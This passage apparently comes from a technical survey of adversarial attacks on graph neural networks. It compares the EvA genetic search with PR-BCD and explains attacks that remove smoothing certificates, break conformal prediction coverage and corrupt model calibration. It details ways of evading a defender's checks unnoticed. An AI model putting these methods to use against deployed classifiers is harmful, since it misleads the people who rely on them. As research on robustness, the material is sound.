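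Geisler and colleagues had reported a far lower accuracy, 23.5%, for PR-BCD on ogbn-arXiv with a nominal budget of 10%. That figure cannot be compared directly with the 47.56% for EvA. Their budget was 10% of all the edges in the graph, which allows perhaps twice as many flips as 10% of the edges at test nodes, and the experiments differ in other ways too.

In a more restricted test, the attacker controlled 1,000 random nodes of ogbn-arXiv, like someone who buys accounts on a social network, and tried to make the model misclassify 1,500 others. EvA lowered accuracy to 59.3% at a budget of 1%, compared with 64.89% for PR-BCD. At a budget of 5%, the difference shrank to less than one percentage point.

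### Why a single target needs a surrogate again

Accuracy is a useful fitness function only if small improvements in the attack change it. With 281 attacked nodes, accuracy can take 282 values, and in a large population some candidates will cause one more error than others. With a single target, accuracy is either 0 or 1, so until a candidate succeeds, all candidates have the same fitness and tournament selection picks parents at random.

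In the six-paper graph, adding the link 2–5 lowers paper 1's logit margin from 0.469 to 0.303, while adding 1–3 raises it to 0.648. The model still classifies paper 1 correctly in both cases, so accuracy doesn't show that the first link is better for the attacker. The tanh margin does, with fitness values of −0.294 for 2–5 and −0.570 for 1–3. Akhondzadeh and colleagues returned to the tanh margin for targeted attacks because their search, though it needs no gradient, needs a score that changes before the attack succeeds.

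They then attacked nodes of Cora ML one at a time, raising the number of allowed flips from one up to ten until the prediction changed. PR-BCD failed on 16 nodes and EvA on only 2. PR-BCD did better with one flip, and EvA with two or more. This compares the optimisers more cleanly than the global attacks do, because both methods had the same objective and loss.

PR-BCD's success with one flip is a little surprising, since an attacker could try all 2,809 possible links of the target. EvA's general settings may explain it. Crossover has nothing to combine when a list has only one entry, and at a mutation rate of 1%, EvA tests only about ten new flips per generation. With larger budgets, the flips interact and EvA can combine them. Mujkanovic and colleagues had found a greedy brute-force search especially effective on single targets, but the comparison did not include it.

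### Taking away certificates

EvA needs only a score for each altered graph, so an attacker can use objectives whose gradients would be hard to define. Akhondzadeh and colleagues first used it against randomised smoothing, which classifies each node by majority vote over randomly altered copies of the graph. A node gets a certificate if the winning class has a large enough share of the votes, and the certified ratio is the share of nodes with a certificate.

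In their experiment, each random copy lacked each existing edge with probability 0.4 and gained each missing edge with probability 0.001. The certificate covered up to three deletions. A copy of the current graph lacks any three given edges with probability 0.4³ = 6.4%. If an attacker deletes those edges, 99.7% of the copies lack all three. In the worst case, all the votes for the wrong class come from copies that lack all three edges, so the right class must win about half of those copies too. The certificate therefore requires the right class to win at least 93.6% + 3.2%, or about 97%, of the votes on the current graph.

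An attacker who lowers a node's vote from 98% to 90% removes the certificate without changing the prediction. EvA can use the number of nodes above the threshold as its fitness. Drawing new random copies for every candidate would be slow, so the attacker reuses copies of the clean graph and redraws only the flipped edges. The reused copies don't give a statistically valid certificate, but they are good enough to guide the search, and the final evaluation uses proper sampling.

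Against an adversarially trained GPRGNN on Cora ML, an attack with a budget of 5% pushed the certified accuracy, the share of nodes with a correct and certified prediction, below the accuracy of a network that ignores links. The smoothed model's ordinary accuracy hardly changed, so a defender who only checks accuracy on labelled nodes would not notice the attack. Each certificate remains valid for the graph on which the defender computed it, so the result does not refute any of them. The attacker changes far more than three edges and aims to leave the defender without a certificate.

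### Breaking conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction replaces a single predicted class with a set of classes that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The defender sets aside some labelled nodes for calibration and records the probability the model gives to each one's true class. If 90% of these probabilities are at least 0.2, the set for a new node contains every class with a probability of at least 0.2. The guarantee requires the calibration nodes and the new nodes to be exchangeable, meaning roughly that they are random draws from the same source. Coverage is the share of new nodes whose set contains the true class.

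Suppose the model gives a node probabilities of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15, the second class is correct, and the prediction set contains every class with a probability above 0.2. The model misclassifies the node, but the set contains the true class. If an attacker lowers the second probability to 0.18 and raises the first, the set loses the true class while the predicted class stays the same. A loss that ignores misclassified nodes would not reward this change, although it lowers coverage. An attacker may instead raise the third probability above 0.2, which makes the set larger and less useful.

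EvA can use coverage or the average set size directly as its fitness. The attacker does not know which unlabelled nodes the defender will use for calibration, so it uses all of them during the search. Akhondzadeh and colleagues found that coverage on Cora ML fell quickly as the budget grew, and more slowly for an adversarially trained GCN. When the objective was average set size, the attack enlarged the prediction sets of both models. They believe this is the first structural attack on conformal prediction for inductive GNNs. The attack shows that the coverage guarantee fails when someone alters the graph after calibration, but without a gradient-based attack for comparison, we can't tell whether breaking the guarantee requires a genetic search.

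### Corrupting a model's confidence

Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, studied an attacker who tries to make a model's confidence wrong without changing its predicted classes. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size.

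Unlike EvA, this attack uses gradients and white-box access. The attacker may change only the target node's own links and must leave its predicted class unchanged. An overconfidence attack raises the probability of that class towards 1. An underconfidence attack lowers it, which is harder because another class can easily become the most probable.

An earlier attack on image classifiers minimised the gap between the two highest probabilities. Consider the outputs (0.40, 0.39, 0.11, 0.10) and (0.28, 0.24, 0.24, 0.24). The gap is smaller in the first case, but the second has lower confidence and is less likely to change class after another small change. Dang and colleagues therefore minimised the distance from equal probabilities for all C classes, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

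L = Σ_k p_k · ln( C · p_k ).

This loss is 0.18 for the first output and 0.002 for the second.

The search also changes in three ways. The attacker multiplies each edge's gradient score by an estimate of the gap between the top two classes after the flip. If the gap is 0.10 and a flip would reduce it by 0.15 according to the gradient, the factor is −0.05, which reverses the score's sign and discourages the flip. If a flip changes the class anyway, the attacker switches to a loss that restores it. Finally, beam search keeps several of the best altered graphs at each step instead of one.

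In a comparison on 100 attacks, the new method always kept the predicted class and lowered confidence by 0.364 on average. A simple gradient attack succeeded 76 times and lowered confidence by 0.285. Random changes to the target's links also kept the class every time and lowered confidence by 0.237, about two thirds as much as the new method, which means much of the effect does not depend on choosing links carefully.

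The next table shows the effect of beam search separately from the other changes for a GCN with temperature scaling, a common calibration method that divides all logits by one number. Each entry is the ECE after an underconfidence attack.

| Attack | Cora | Cora ML | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap loss, simple search | 0.048 | 0.041 | 0.065 | 0.074 |
| New losses and reranking | 0.071 | 0.050 | 0.061 | 0.074 |
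| The same with beam search | 0.089 | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.135 |

The new losses and reranking helped on Cora and Cora ML but not on Citeseer or PubMed, while beam search helped on all four. How much each change helps depends on the calibration method. With GATS, which adjusts the temperature for each node, the new loss alone nearly doubled the ECE on Cora, from 0.054 to 0.104. Dang and colleagues always added beam search last, so the table doesn't show how much it would have helped with the old loss.

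They also derived the ECE that a perfect attack would cause. If every prediction has the lowest possible confidence, 1/K for K classes, the ECE is the accuracy minus 1/K, so a more accurate model is more exposed to an underconfidence attack. They claim the same for overconfidence and give the formula ((K − 2) · accuracy + 1)/K. This does not agree with the usual definition of ECE, which gives 1 − accuracy if every prediction has a confidence of 1. That value is smaller for a more accurate model, and zero for a model that is always right.

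The experiments fit the usual definition better. Overconfidence attacks raised the ECE in 13 of 20 combinations of dataset and calibration method, left it unchanged in one, and lowered it in six. On PubMed with the CaGCN calibration method, it fell from 0.130 to 0.088. Making correct predictions more confident can improve the calibration of an underconfident model.

DCGC, a calibration method that reweights links to favour informative ones, was the least affected by underconfidence attacks. On Cora, its ECE was 0.028 under both the simplest and the strongest versions. This may be because DCGC makes confidence more robust, or because the attacker's gradients are a poor guide to a model that reweights its links, as they were for several of the defended models that Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked.
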